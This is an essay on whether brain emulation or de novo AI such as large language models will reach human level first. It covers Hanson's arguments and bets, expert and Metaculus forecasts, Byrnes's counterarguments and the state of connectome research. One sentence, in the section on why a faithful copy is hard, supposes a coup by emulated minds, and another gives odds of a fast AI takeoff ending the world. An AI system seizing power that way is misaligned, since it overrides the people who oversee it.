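# Brain emulation or AI first: how large language models changed the debate

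## Why some expected brain emulation to come before other AI

Whole brain emulation (emulation, for short) is a proposed way of running a particular person's mind on a computer. Engineers would scan the person's brain in fine detail, build a computer model from the scan and run it. If the model were good enough, it would behave as that brain would, with the same memories, habits and skills. De novo AI is machine intelligence that people design or train without copying any particular brain. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are de novo AI.

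The fairly small group of people who wrote about the subject once debated whether brain emulation or other AI would reach human level first. The best-known defender of the emulation-first view is Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes an economy in which emulated people, or "ems", do nearly all the work, because an employer can train one em for a job and then copy it a million times. Hanson expected cheap ems within perhaps a century, and thought other AI would be less than halfway to human abilities when they arrived.

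### What an emulation needs

Hanson likes to explain the idea through old software. Suppose a useful program runs only on an obsolete computer. A programmer could watch the program run, guess how it works, and write a new one that behaves the same way. Or the programmer could write an emulator, which makes a new computer behave like the old one so that the program runs unchanged. To write the emulator, the programmer needs to understand the old machine but, as Hanson told the science journalist Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, doesn't need to understand how the software works. In the analogy, the brain's cells are the machine and the mind is the software.

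Hanson thought an emulation would need three technologies: fast, cheap computers; brain scans with enough spatial and chemical detail; and models of how every type of brain cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. He thought none of these was good enough yet, but that all three probably would be within roughly a century.

When Horgan objected that engineers can hardly expect to emulate brains that scientists can't explain, Hanson answered that a partial understanding would be enough. Engineers would need to know how each cell type processes signals, but not why the whole arrangement produces thought. The approach is attractive mainly because it replaces an open-ended scientific problem with a very large engineering job whose parts one can at least list.

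### Early dates for emulation

The standard early reference is *Whole brain emulation*, a roadmap by the Oxford researchers Sandberg and Bostrom (2008). It presented emulation as the ultimate goal of computational neuroscience and noted that copyable brains might have a very large economic impact.

Later writers often cite 2064 as the median date for emulation but disagree about where the number comes from. Its source is *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg 2014), a later paper by one of the roadmap's two authors, rather than the roadmap itself. A Monte Carlo model runs the same calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs and reports the spread of results. Sandberg's inputs covered the computing power an emulation would require, the money available, and progress in scanning and neuroscience. In runs where emulation came early, a coarse level of detail had usually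 turned out to be enough, while computing power was more often the obstacle in runs where it came late.

When Hanson discussed the paper on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he quoted a median of 2059, with a 25% chance by 2047 and a 75% chance by 2074. His median differs from the other reported figure by five years, most likely because two versions of the paper circulated. Both medians apply only if emulation ever arrives, and that condition matters more than the gap. Sandberg's model also left a substantial chance that it never would, because he assumed that around 2040 the cost of computing would permanently stop falling relative to the funds a project could raise. Hanson found that assumption wildly implausible. He allowed that costs might fall more slowly, but saw no reason for them to stop falling while artificial computing remained far more expensive than the biological kind.

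Both men expected emulation around the second half of this century or slightly later. It would come first only if AI built from scratch took longer. Hanson thought it would, because he expected progress on such AI to be very slow and believed that copying a finely adapted system takes less work than reinventing it.

### The premise that AI would be slow

Hanson gathered evidence on AI timelines by asking researchers about past progress. In *AI Progress Estimate*, written in 2012 after a conference on uncertainty in AI, he guessed that his own subfield had covered about 5–10% of the distance to human-level ability over the previous twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. Over the next five years, he put the same question to experts he met at talks and workshops. He asked about each subfield as people had conceived of it twenty years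 earlier, so that researchers couldn't redefine it to fit whatever had gone well.

AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), a page that the forecasting research group kept updating, collects the answers. Combined with the remarks Hanson noted down, they look like this:

| Year | Respondent | Subfield | Distance covered in 20 years | Trend reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Several conference attendees | Probability-related AI | 5–10% | Steady |
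| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | Steady |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | Steady |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | None given |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | None given |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | None given |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Speeding up |
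| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early human vision processing | 5% | Slowing |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slowing |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | None given |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Speeding up in the last 2–3 years |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Speeding up in the last 5 years |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Speeding up in the last 5 years |
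| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Human-understandable explanation | Under 0.5% | None given |

A field that covers 5% of the distance to human-level AI in twenty years needs 400 years to cover all of it, and a field that covers 10% needs 200. Hanson concluded that, at current rates, human-level AI was at least a century off and "maybe a great many centuries". The same arithmetic fits the claim in his book, since AI would have covered another 25–50% of the distance in the century before ems arrived.

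Hanson called this an outside view, meaning a forecast based on the track record of similar efforts rather than the details of the case at hand. The method is reasonable, because people who plan projects from the details are notoriously optimistic, and AI researchers had been promising a lot for a long time. Hanson also doubted that progress would be "lumpy", with one advance covering most of the remaining distance to human-level AI. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he still put human-level AI at least a century away.

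But researchers gave very different answers when asked directly for a date. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* lists four expert polls from 2014 with median dates for human-level AI between 2040 and 2050. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, asked how a field could be thirty or forty years from its goal when its parts had moved 5 or 10% of the way in twenty. One explanation she considered was that Hanson's small sample happened to include slow subfields, or people who were hard to impress. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, in its 2016 review of such surveys, described his sample as "people Robin Hanson happened to ask about AI progress".

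AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* later applied Hanson's division to his own data and to a larger 2016 survey of machine learning researchers that had asked much the same question. Hanson's data gave a median wait of 372 years, counting from 2020, and the 2016 survey gave 36. Seniority accounts for part of the gap, because Hanson had asked only people with twenty years in their field. The eight such people in the 2016 survey implied a wait of 142 years, while those with under ten years' experience implied 24. The veterans' longer estimates are not necessarily more accurate, since 67% of the 2016 respondents said that progress in their subfield was accelerating, and a researcher who averages over twenty mostly slow years will miss a recent change of pace.

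Hanson's own table shows a hint of that change. Nobody in it reported any acceleration in 2012, but from mid-2015 on, everyone who commented on the trend did, and placed it within the previous few years. A straight-line extrapolation can't account for this acceleration, so the centuries-long estimate seems to be only a projection of the pace before about 2012. Expert forecasts have since moved toward earlier dates. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report a median of 2047 in the latest large expert survey, and central estimates in the 2030s from prediction markets.

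### The premise that copying beats reinventing

Hanson bases the other half of the argument on examples such as bacteria, cities, languages and legal codes, rather than on surveys. Each has accumulated a vast number of small adjustments to its surroundings and to other complicated systems. Hardly anyone redesigns such a system from scratch, because rediscovering all those adjustments would take enormous effort. Instead, people modify the old system or build a new framework that can take in most of the old detail.

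He adds that the human mind is among the most intricately adapted systems we know of, and that the world economy has in turn adapted to the details of human minds. An emulation would inherit all of this because it copies a human mind, which would give it a strong competitive advantage over a new kind of worker whose makers had to reinvent it piece by piece.

Hanson's argument that copying a brain would be easier than designing an AI is a good one, and it would keep some force even if AI turned out to be less than centuries away. But it doesn't establish by itself which would come first. Copying may be easier in principle and still be impossible until scanners and cell models are ready, so Hanson's conclusion requires AI designed from scratch to take long enough for those tools to be developed. The argument also depends on most of the brain's detail mattering for useful work. If much of it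 serves only to keep a biological organ running, a designer can leave it out.

### The bet with Joshua Fox

Hanson agreed to bet money on his view, at even odds, against Joshua Fox. The bet was on which kind of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with human-level ability in all areas) would dominate first. Fox announced the agreement on the forum LessWrong, in *Bets on an Extreme Future*, and Hanson announced it on his blog. They had agreed by 17 July 2017, when Fox mentioned the bet in a comment at Econlib (2017), under a post about a different wager.

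The bet is settled when non-biological intelligence of human level or above first controls more computing power than ordinary biological humans do, counting human brains at their equivalent in computer operations. If emulation-based AGI controls more computing power than other AGI at that moment, Fox owes Hanson the current value of $3,000 invested in S&P 500-like stock funds on the day of the bet. If other AGI controls more, Hanson owes Fox the same amount. The bet is void if its terms no longer make sense by then, for instance if nobody can tell which devices control which.

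The original wording, "closely based on or derived from emulations", was ambiguous because an AI might borrow heavily from neuroscience without copying anyone's brain. So in a paragraph dated 16 August, the two men added a spectrum. One end is an emulation of the specific cell connections in a particular human brain, and the other is the general algorithms typical of AI journals at the time. The man whose end is closer to the actual outcome wins.

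The test measures dominance, so Hanson could win even if a de novo system reached human level first, provided ems had overtaken it by the time machines passed humans in computing power. If the even odds reflected his beliefs, Hanson thought that if some AGI prevailed, it was at least as likely as not to be emulation. He made a much weaker claim to Horgan, saying only that the em scenario had more than the one percent chance he thought enough to justify a book.

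### Objections in 2016

The view that brain emulation would come before other AI was a minority view well before large language models, and the reviews of *The Age of Em* show why. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander wrote the most searching one, *Book Review* (2016), on Slate Star Codex.

Alexander complained that Hanson held AI forecasts to a stricter standard than emulation forecasts. Hanson acknowledged that AI researchers generally expected human-level AI in under fifty years, but he set aside formal surveys of hundreds of them in favour of his own informal conversations. As far as Alexander could tell, Hanson had not asked a single neuroscientist when brain scanning and simulation might be ready, and had relied on a few hopeful articles by futurists. This criticism seems right, and it damages Hanson's case, because the emulation-first view depends on comparing the two timelines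 and he had been sceptical of only one.

Alexander also reversed the argument from complexity. He wrote that engineers have always built new technology before understanding the relevant biology. Cars don't have artificial muscles, the Wright brothers' first plane did not flap its wings, and power stations don't use the chemistry by which cells release energy. These examples suggest the opposite of the bacteria and legal code examples, and the disagreement is about what sort of thing a mind is. A few principles may be enough to produce intelligence, as they were for flight, or intelligence may consist mostly of its details, as a language or a city does.

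The nematode worm has only a few neurons and is about the easiest animal to simulate, yet Alexander called the record of attempts "a litany of failures". Nobody was sure how much small molecules or glial cells (brain cells that are not neurons) mattered to brain function. Those doubts matter for Hanson's claim that models of each cell type would be enough, because researchers must first know what to include in the models.

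Peter McCluskey replied eleven days later in *AGI Timelines* (2016), on his blog Bayesian Investor. He was more favourable to Hanson's method. He pointed out that research on forecasting favours combining inside and outside views, so it was useful to have both the formal surveys and the informal one. But he doubted how much the informal survey could support, because the experts did not agree even on whether progress was steady, speeding up or slowing down.

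Hanson had also relied on the median subfield, which makes sense if human-level AI needs success in many subfields at once. If "subfield" means a rival strategy for producing intelligence, the median is not very informative, because a few successful strategies can make the rest obsolete. McCluskey's example was genetic algorithms, which search for solutions by imitating natural selection and were already losing ground to neural networks. He gave Hanson about a 15% chance of being basically right about the timing of other AI, even granting Hanson's assumptions about ems.

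## Robin Hanson's view since large language models

Hanson has made two bets related to language models and has already lost one. He bet that OpenAI's GPT models, which power ChatGPT, would earn less than $1 billion from customers before 2025. On Metaculus, a site that pools forecasts, 360 forecasters gave him a 0.1% chance of winning (*Will Robin Hanson win a bet*).

They were right. *When will OpenAI's revenue run rate exceed $10B?*, another forecasting question, quotes the AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner on reports that OpenAI was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year in August 2023 and $2 billion a year in February 2024. If growth was smooth, the company took in about $700 million between those dates and passed $1 billion by the spring, not counting revenue from before August. *Try o3 pro in ChatGPT for $1*, an essay on whether AI is a bubble, cites a headline that puts revenue for all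 of 2024 at $3.7 billion. The bet was not about emulation, but losing it is awkward for Hanson because it was an economic forecast and he thinks people should judge AI by its economic effects.

The other bet, with the AI researcher Matthew Barnett, may stay open for decades. It will be settled when US labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, falls below 10%. Hanson wins if em-like automation is then contributing more to GDP than other AI automation, and Barnett wins if it is contributing less. Barnett asked forecasters about the bet in *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, and they gave Hanson about a 3% chance of winning.

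Participation is far from that level, at about 61.9% according to Futurism's *Cloudy Forecast*. The article also reports a survey in which economists expected participation to fall only to 59.3% by 2030, even in a scenario where AI completes years of research in days.

Barnett's title is about whether ems will come before de novo AGI, but the terms depend on which kind of automation is bigger at a particular moment. As with the Fox bet, Hanson could win even if de novo AI reached human level first. *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, a blog post Hanson wrote after the book, describes how ems might overtake other software. Computers have been gaining on human workers partly because their hardware keeps improving and brains don't. Ems would run on the same hardware as other software, so other software would lose that advantage. Hanson expected cheap ems to displace most human workers quickly and to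 win back many of the jobs people had already lost to computers. In that case, ems themselves would push participation below 10%.

In the book, Hanson had put the chance that his analysis would usefully inform the future at 5% or more. In the same post, he put the chance that it would be a useful guide at 80%, and offered to bet on it at even odds. He thought the book would still be relevant if ems earned only 10% of world income soon after they appeared, so the 80% was not his estimate of the chance that ems would come first.

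### Ems and language models compared

Hanson discussed the comparison in *Is AGI Far?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution released on 27 February 2024. He also compared the human brain to legacy software, meaning old code that an organisation still depends on and would find very expensive to replace. A bank may run on programs whose authors retired long ago, because they contain decades of fixes for problems that nobody remembers. As in his emulator analogy, moving such a program to new machines is usually cheaper than writing a new one.

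A company could run as many copies of an em or a language model as its computers could handle, and both get their abilities from people. But an em would get them from one person's brain, along with that person's memories and temperament, while a language model gets them from the writing of many people.

Hanson also thinks ems are much easier to predict than language models. In a 2026 interview with Info-Tech Research Group, *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, he said we already know a lot about human brains and their inclinations, whereas language models could still develop in a vast number of directions. Predictability is a good reason to write a book about ems, but it isn't evidence that they will come first.

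Hanson's case for the brain as a competitor depends on how software ages. Programmers say that code "rots" when each change makes the next one harder, until it is easier to start again. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, Hanson argued that artificial software relies heavily on modularity, which means building a system from separate parts with simple connections. He thought modularity makes a system smaller and quicker to build but also makes it rot faster. He expected the brain's software to be far more integrated and abstract, and thought that for a long time only unrealistically large investments could make artificial software as good as brains at the tasks where brains excel.

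I don't think this argument applies well to language models. Programmers train one large network on everything at once instead of assembling its abilities as separate modules, and the result is closer to the integrated design that Hanson attributed to brains. A company with an outdated model can train a new one on newer text. Companies have also made investments that might have looked unrealistic when he wrote the post.

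### Why he expected slow progress

In the 2024 interview, Hanson also doubted that human-level AI would arrive soon, partly because he thinks chess and routine benchmarks are poor guides to how AI will perform in the economy. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and hardly anyone's job changed. Benchmarks mostly consist of well-defined problems that a machine can attempt by itself, while an accountant or nurse spends much of the day working out what the problem is and getting other people to act on it.

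Hanson also argued that computing power has grown exponentially while automation has grown steadily. Both trends can hold if jobs differ enormously in how much computing they require. For example, if every tenfold increase in computing power let machines take over another 2% of jobs, computing power could grow exponentially for decades while automation rose at a steady, modest pace.

But similar reasoning can give a much earlier date. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu counted nine or ten tenfold increases in the computing used for AI over the previous ten years. He said these had brought mastery of games such as Go and Dota, then sophisticated language, and then perhaps abstract reasoning and coding. The time left until human-level AI depends on how many such abilities are still missing. A researcher who counts abilities this way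 may reasonably expect human-level AI within decades, much sooner than one who extrapolates the share of jobs already automated.

The timeline discussed in the interview for full human-level AI was the next 60 to 90 years, or about 2084 to 2114. At the typical pace in Hanson's earlier survey, researchers would cover only 15–45% of the distance in that time, so reaching human-level AI by then would require faster progress than the survey found.

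Hanson also still rejects the idea of a sudden jump in AI and expects gradual progress. Hanania reports in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* that Hanson put the chance of a fast AI takeoff ending the world at under 1%. The pace of progress matters for emulation too. If one team suddenly invented a system that did nearly all mental work better than anyone else, no jobs would be left by the time ems arrived. If AI instead improves through many separate tools, plenty of tasks may remain for them.

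Hanson still held this position in 2025. When a reader objected that AI, unlike the internet, was likely to become a cheap substitute for human brains, he answered that people had promised the same thing in every earlier automation boom. He also said he would bet that neither unemployment nor AI's economic impact would be far outside its usual range at the end of the decade.

### The innovation pause

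Another reason Hanson thinks human-level AI could be a long way off is that innovation may stop for several centuries. He discussed this possibility in 2024 and explained his reasoning at length in the Info-Tech interview.

Hanson said that three centuries ago the world had hundreds of thousands of small peasant cultures. They were poor and changed slowly, and famine or war often destroyed the ones with harmful habits. Today there are only a few large cultures, which are rich and peaceful enough to survive harmful habits. They also change much faster, partly because people now admire those who try to change them. Hanson thinks these cultures are therefore drifting toward habits that don't sustain them, and he considers falling fertility the clearest example.

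If fertility stays low, population will shrink, and Hanson expects innovation to slow as the economy gets smaller. Insular groups that still have many children, such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews), could displace today's civilisation within a few centuries. They might then grow rich and decline in the same way. Hanson thinks brain emulations will probably arrive eventually, but perhaps only after someone works out how to end this cycle.

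A pause of this kind would hold back emulation as well as other AI, because brain scanners, cell models and cheap computers all depend on the same economy. People might even lose AI they already have. The 2024 interview touched on technologies that a society loses when its economy shrinks too far to support them, and advanced chips are a plausible example, since a chip factory needs an enormous market to pay for itself. So the pause improves the odds of emulation coming first only if it stops AI short of human level. Some later society would then resume work on both, and I see no strong reason to expect either emulation or other AI to come first.

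Hanson told Info-Tech that advanced AI would plausibly solve the fertility problem if people let AIs multiply as fast as the market would support. If human-level AI arrives before population falls very far, machines could do the work of the missing people and the pause might never happen. The pause argument therefore depends on AI arriving slowly, so it can't be used as independent evidence that it will.

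### What he has conceded by 2026

Hanson still promotes the em scenario. In 2026 he gave a talk under his book's title at a meeting in Puerto Rico run by the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports work on emerging technologies. But in the Info-Tech interview he said he had come to "fear and maybe even expect" that the future in his book would arrive later than he had hoped. He blamed this delay mainly on the cultural decline described above, not on the success of language models.

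Hanson has also changed his mind about how useful these models are, or at least changed how he uses them. In *AI #170*, a 2026 issue of his newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Hanson as saying that language models now "sit-next-to-you-all-the-time" and do what he tells them.

Hanson doesn't think the current boom will lead to human-level AI. He told Info-Tech that bursts of excitement about AI have come roughly every thirty years for over a century, and that each time some people thought the new technique would take over everything. He expects this burst to fade like the others. But he said any burst could be the last, so he wants people to be able to insure themselves now against losing their jobs to robots.

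Hanson said it was not obvious that ems would be the first kind of human-level AI, but that there was still "a substantial chance" of it. The only number he gave was "at least a 1% chance", the same minimum he had used years earlier to justify writing a book about ems. His actual estimate could be well above that. The 1% is not a revision of his earlier 80% figure, which was for a different claim.

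### Do language models inherit what Hanson thought only a copy could carry?

Hanson defended his side of the Fox bet by arguing that inheriting the detail of human minds beats reinventing it. Language models pose a difficulty for this argument because their makers trained them on an enormous amount of human writing, which is neither copying a brain nor reinventing everything.

Hanson's recent arguments make the difficulty worse. He told Info-Tech that AIs are literally our descendants, since a descendant, in Darwinian terms, is anything that has some of your features because you passed them on. He added that for a million years humans have passed on their features less through DNA than by copying one another's behaviour, and that AIs would "inherit our world culture". If so, much of the detail that makes people useful is in their culture, and a machine can learn a good part of it without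 a brain scan. His 2017 examples of systems too intricate to redesign included languages and legal codes, which are both available to a language model as text.

Some evidence from neuroscience points the same way. Slashdot's *How Much Do AI Models Resemble a Brain?* summarises an article by the science journalist Mordechai Rorvig on work by researchers at EPFL in Switzerland, MIT and Georgia Tech. The researchers revisited earlier findings that activity inside language models correlates strongly with signals from the human language network, the part of the brain that processes language. The correlation suggests that training on text can reproduce some of the ways the brain handles language. But two systems can have correlated activity and still work differently, and the language network is only one part of the brain.

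Text also leaves out much of what people know. They rarely write down how they keep their balance, calm an angry customer or notice that a machine sounds wrong, and no collection of documents contains everything a particular person remembers. An em would have this knowledge from the start. The inheritance argument is therefore strongest for office work, where much of the job is already done in writing, and weakest for physical skills and for anything that depends on being a specific person.

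Hanson's answer in the Info-Tech interview was mostly about a different problem. He worried that if AIs all inherited one world culture, they would have too little variety and would drift into bad habits, as people have. He may be right, but his worry accepts that AIs do inherit human culture. I think he was largely right that copying beats reinventing, but wrong to assume that the copying had to start with a brain. Being right about copying doesn't help him with Fox, because language models are much closer to ordinary AI algorithms than to a copy of anyone's brain. *The Age of Em* may still be useful for thinking about language models. One reader commented under *Why Age of Em Will Happen* that ems seemed unlikely, but that the book's economics often came to mind when imagining a world with abundant language models.

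### His economic test in 2026

If AI's effect on the economy is the right test, revenue is the easiest part to check. A comment on the LessWrong post *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* cites reported OpenAI revenue of $13.1 billion for 2025 and an annual rate of $25 billion by February 2026. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* estimates that OpenAI's revenue grew by 200–300% in 2025 and Anthropic's by about 800%. A fast-growing software company's growth rate normally falls by a third to a half each time its revenue doubles, so growth this fast is close to unprecedented at such a size.

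But the amounts are still small compared with the whole economy. US GDP is roughly $30 trillion a year, and $25 billion is less than 0.1% of that. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of how much AI helps its users. Hanson expects competition, including from open Chinese models, to push prices down to the cost of running the systems, in which case AI could become very useful while the companies selling it earn little.

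Hanson can still say that AI hasn't transformed the economy, but the industry's size today is weak evidence of how big it will be in a few years. If OpenAI's revenue tripled every year from $25 billion, it would reach about $2 trillion in four years, though it will probably grow more slowly. Hanson lost the GPT bet because he underestimated this kind of growth, and he could be making the same mistake with his 2025 offer to bet that unemployment will stay normal through the end of the decade.

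## Why most forecasters now expect AI to come first

Hanson's "substantial chance" that ems will come first is far higher than most forecasters would give. Metaculus has had this question open since 6 November 2016: *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence?* In late 2025, the question's 434 forecasters put the chance at about 1%.

Metaculus' *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI*, another copy of the question, resolves as "yes" if someone creates a working, lasting and sane emulated human before any other digital system matches people at most or all core cognitive abilities. The emulation has to simulate a brain's connectome, a map of its neurons and their connections. If nobody has built either kind of machine by 1 January 2060, the question resolves as "ambiguous".

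That deadline matters when comparing the 1% with Hanson's view. He thinks human-level AI may take until 2084 or later, in which case the question will probably expire without an answer. The 1% therefore covers only futures in which AI or emulation succeeds before 2060, and in most of those AI progressed quickly. A forecaster could accept the 1% and still give emulation a fair chance of arriving first if AI takes longer.

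The Metaculus question also can't show how much language models changed people's minds, because the readings all seem to be recent. The forecast was 1.3% shortly before it reached 1%, and another copy of the question, with 429 forecasters, has it at 1.5%. Some of the scepticism certainly predates 2020, since reviewers of *The Age of Em* were already doubtful in 2016.

Forecasters gave similar answers to a related question. On a question linked from Aldred's page *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* (2024), 89 forecasters gave a 1% chance that mind uploading, another name for emulating a person, will happen before AGI. In October 2024, 71 forecasters gave Hanson's side of Barnett's bet a slightly higher chance, 3%, which makes sense because his side can win even if ems don't come first.

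### Comparing the dates

Forecasters also expect emulation to take decades. The Metaculus question *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) had a median forecast of November 2073 among 173 forecasters, nine years later than the 2064 date often cited from Sandberg's model. A slightly earlier reading had a median of March 2073 and a range from December 2041 to 2204.

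The median forecast for AI is much earlier than the one for brain emulation. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with strong forecasting records, in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected the system in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

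The two medians are 23 years apart, but they measure different things. The panel's AGI must be sold at a competitive price, while the emulation question requires only a first success. The panel's date also leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, and the Metaculus groups are small and self-selected. Still, these differences mostly make the AI test harder to pass, so they don't account for AI's lead.

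Metaculus normally displays the middle half of a forecast as its range, so the emulation forecast probably implies about a 25% chance of emulation by the end of 2041. If emulation and AI progressed independently, emulation would then have far more than a 1% chance of coming first. The two figures are consistent only if forecasters expect nearly all early emulations to come after AGI, presumably with its help.

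### Why a faithful copy may be harder than brain-inspired AI

The main argument that AI will come first is that brain-inspired AI, which borrows principles from neuroscience without copying any one brain, takes less knowledge to build than a faithful copy does. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* (2020) that scientists can often work out what a brain circuit is for, and write a program that does the same job, long before they understand how the circuit does it.

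Byrnes's best example is a group of thirty-odd neurons that produces rhythmic stomach movements in crabs and lobsters. Researchers have its full wiring diagram and have studied it for decades, but according to a book he quotes, they still can't fully explain how it works. Its output, though, is only a rhythm, which Byrnes could program in one line of code.

Byrnes thinks biological parts are hard to copy because evolution uses any physical effect that happens to help. He compares them to an electronic circuit that the researcher Adrian Thompson evolved in 1996 by a process like natural selection. It had 37 logic gates and did a job that seemed impossible with so few. The circuit ran differently on supposedly identical chips because it relied on quirks such as electromagnetic interactions between components. Neurons probably have similar "side channels", and anyone copying a brain would have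 to find out which ones matter.

Byrnes's follow-up, *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), gives cases from real brains. When a mother nurses, certain neurons release the hormone oxytocin in synchronised bursts every few minutes. Neuroscientists knew what behaviour they wanted to explain and had unusually easy access to the cells, but they took decades to build a model that reproduced the bursts from the cells' properties. In that model, from 2008, the cells release chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals. In another case, a new taste sets off chemical changes in neurons that last three to eight hours, which lets an animal connect a meal with later nausea. A laboratory that tested how those cells respond over only a few seconds would miss the effect.

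Daniel Eth, who has published research on brain emulation, put the chance that emulation would come first at around 3% in a comment on *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?*, a market on the play-money site Manifold. He argued that researchers would have to identify all the important side channels and check that they had modeled them correctly before anyone used the same knowledge to build brain-inspired AGI, or a stranger kind of AI from similar circuits. He said he had once been much more optimistic.

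Eth thought most of that 3% came from scenarios where both technologies take a long time. He gave only about a 1% chance that emulation would come first and arrive by 2053, which is close to the Metaculus figure and shows how much a deadline can lower the estimate. The market stood at 38%, while he calculated that it should be about 2.5%. But hardly anyone had traded in it, so its price is poor evidence against his estimate.

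### The reply that copying needs less understanding

Hanson replies that brains evolved to process signals reliably, so the parts that carry signals should be fairly well insulated from everything else in the cell, and someone copying the brain could ignore most of its physical detail. A commenter under Byrnes's 2020 post quotes an essay in which Hanson points to the 200,000 people who then had artificial ears. The devices don't simulate all the physics of a living ear, but they work well enough for most practical purposes. Hanson adds that people can still do most jobs after a knock on the head or a moderate dose of a drug that interferes with signals between neurons.

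The drug example is good evidence that a copy wouldn't need to be perfect. But an artificial ear supports Byrnes at least as much as Hanson, because its designers knew what an ear is for and built a different device to do the same job. The patient's own brain can also learn to use an imperfect signal. If every part of an emulation is slightly wrong, there is no healthy brain to compensate for the errors.

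Testing is a bigger problem for Hanson's argument. An engineer who has modelled every cell type can run the whole brain and see whether it behaves like a person. If it does, the engineer needs no theory of thought. If it doesn't, the engineer has to find out which of many possible omissions is responsible, and Byrnes argues that this is very hard without knowing what each part does. Engineers would therefore probably need to understand a lot about the brain to finish a copy, even if Hanson is right that a finished copy needs little understanding.

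Byrnes doesn't think emulation is hopeless. He favors mapping a human connectome, working out the brain's algorithms, and then adding one person's learned memories and habits. But publishing those algorithms would let other people build AI from them. He estimated that uploads could exist without other brain-like AGI for "at most a couple years", barring strange events such as a coup by the uploads.

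The success of language models makes emulation less likely to come first. Byrnes and Eth were mostly concerned with AI that draws on neuroscience. Language models are a second, faster rival, and the companies that train them don't have to wait for neuroscientists to discover anything.

### How far emulation has come

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, give the most detailed account of the field since Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap. They divide the work into recording a living brain's activity, mapping its structure after death, and building a model from both. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), adds costs and dates. Together they give this picture:

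| Animal | Recorded | Mapped | Modelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (300 neurons) | About half the neurons, for minutes at a time | Complete, for about ten animals | Crawling and simple sensing |
| Larval zebrafish (about 100,000) | About 80% of the brain, too slowly to catch individual signals | Whole brain imaged, with corrections under way | Some eye movements and responses to visual motion |
| Fruit fly (140,000) | Tens of thousands of neurons | Complete, for adults of both sexes | Parts of feeding and grooming |
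| Mouse (70 million) | Up to a million neurons in the cortex | One cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons | Individual brain regions |

The models are still limited. The fly model uses the real wiring of the whole brain, and its response to simulated sugar matched recordings from live flies reasonably well. But getting that result required silencing most of the brain, and the virtual fly can't fly, learn or court a mate. In 2024, a Chinese team used 14,000 graphics chips to simulate 86 billion neurons, as many as in a human brain. The team had to guess most of the wiring from a brain scan far too coarse to show single cells, so the result shows that big computers can run networks of that size but very little about how to copy a person.

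Researchers building the smaller models lack measurements, not computing power. Schons estimates that a chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple digital neurons, and the worm has only 300. But each digital neuron has at least hundreds of adjustable numbers, such as how strongly it responds to a particular connection, and a wiring diagram doesn't supply enough of the measurements needed to set them. When one group stimulated worm neurons and measured the effect across 23,433 pairs, the signals often didn't travel as expected from the wiring, because some cells communicate by releasing chemicals outside their connections.

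Recording is also harder to scale up than mapping. Researchers can preserve a dead brain and spend years imaging it, but they have to record a living one without damaging it. The best optical methods capture about a million neurons 20 times a second. Recording a whole human brain 200 times a second would take about 860,000 times as much data per second. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2026), recording capacity has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that rate, closing the gap would take about 85 years. Researchers hope to avoid the problem by learning to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure and chemistry, but nobody has yet shown that this works for a whole brain.

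### What a human connectome would cost

Mapping costs have fallen much more encouragingly. The first worm connectome, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Recent projects on small animals cost about $100, and the summary projects about $1 by 2030. Multiplying each figure by the 86 billion neurons in a human brain gives:

| Cost per neuron | Implied cost of a human connectome |
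|---|---|
| $16,500 (1986) | $1.4 quadrillion |
| $100 (recent small-animal projects) | $8.6 trillion |
| $1 (projected for 2030) | $86 billion |
| $0.01 (Schons's target for a billion-dollar project) | $860 million |

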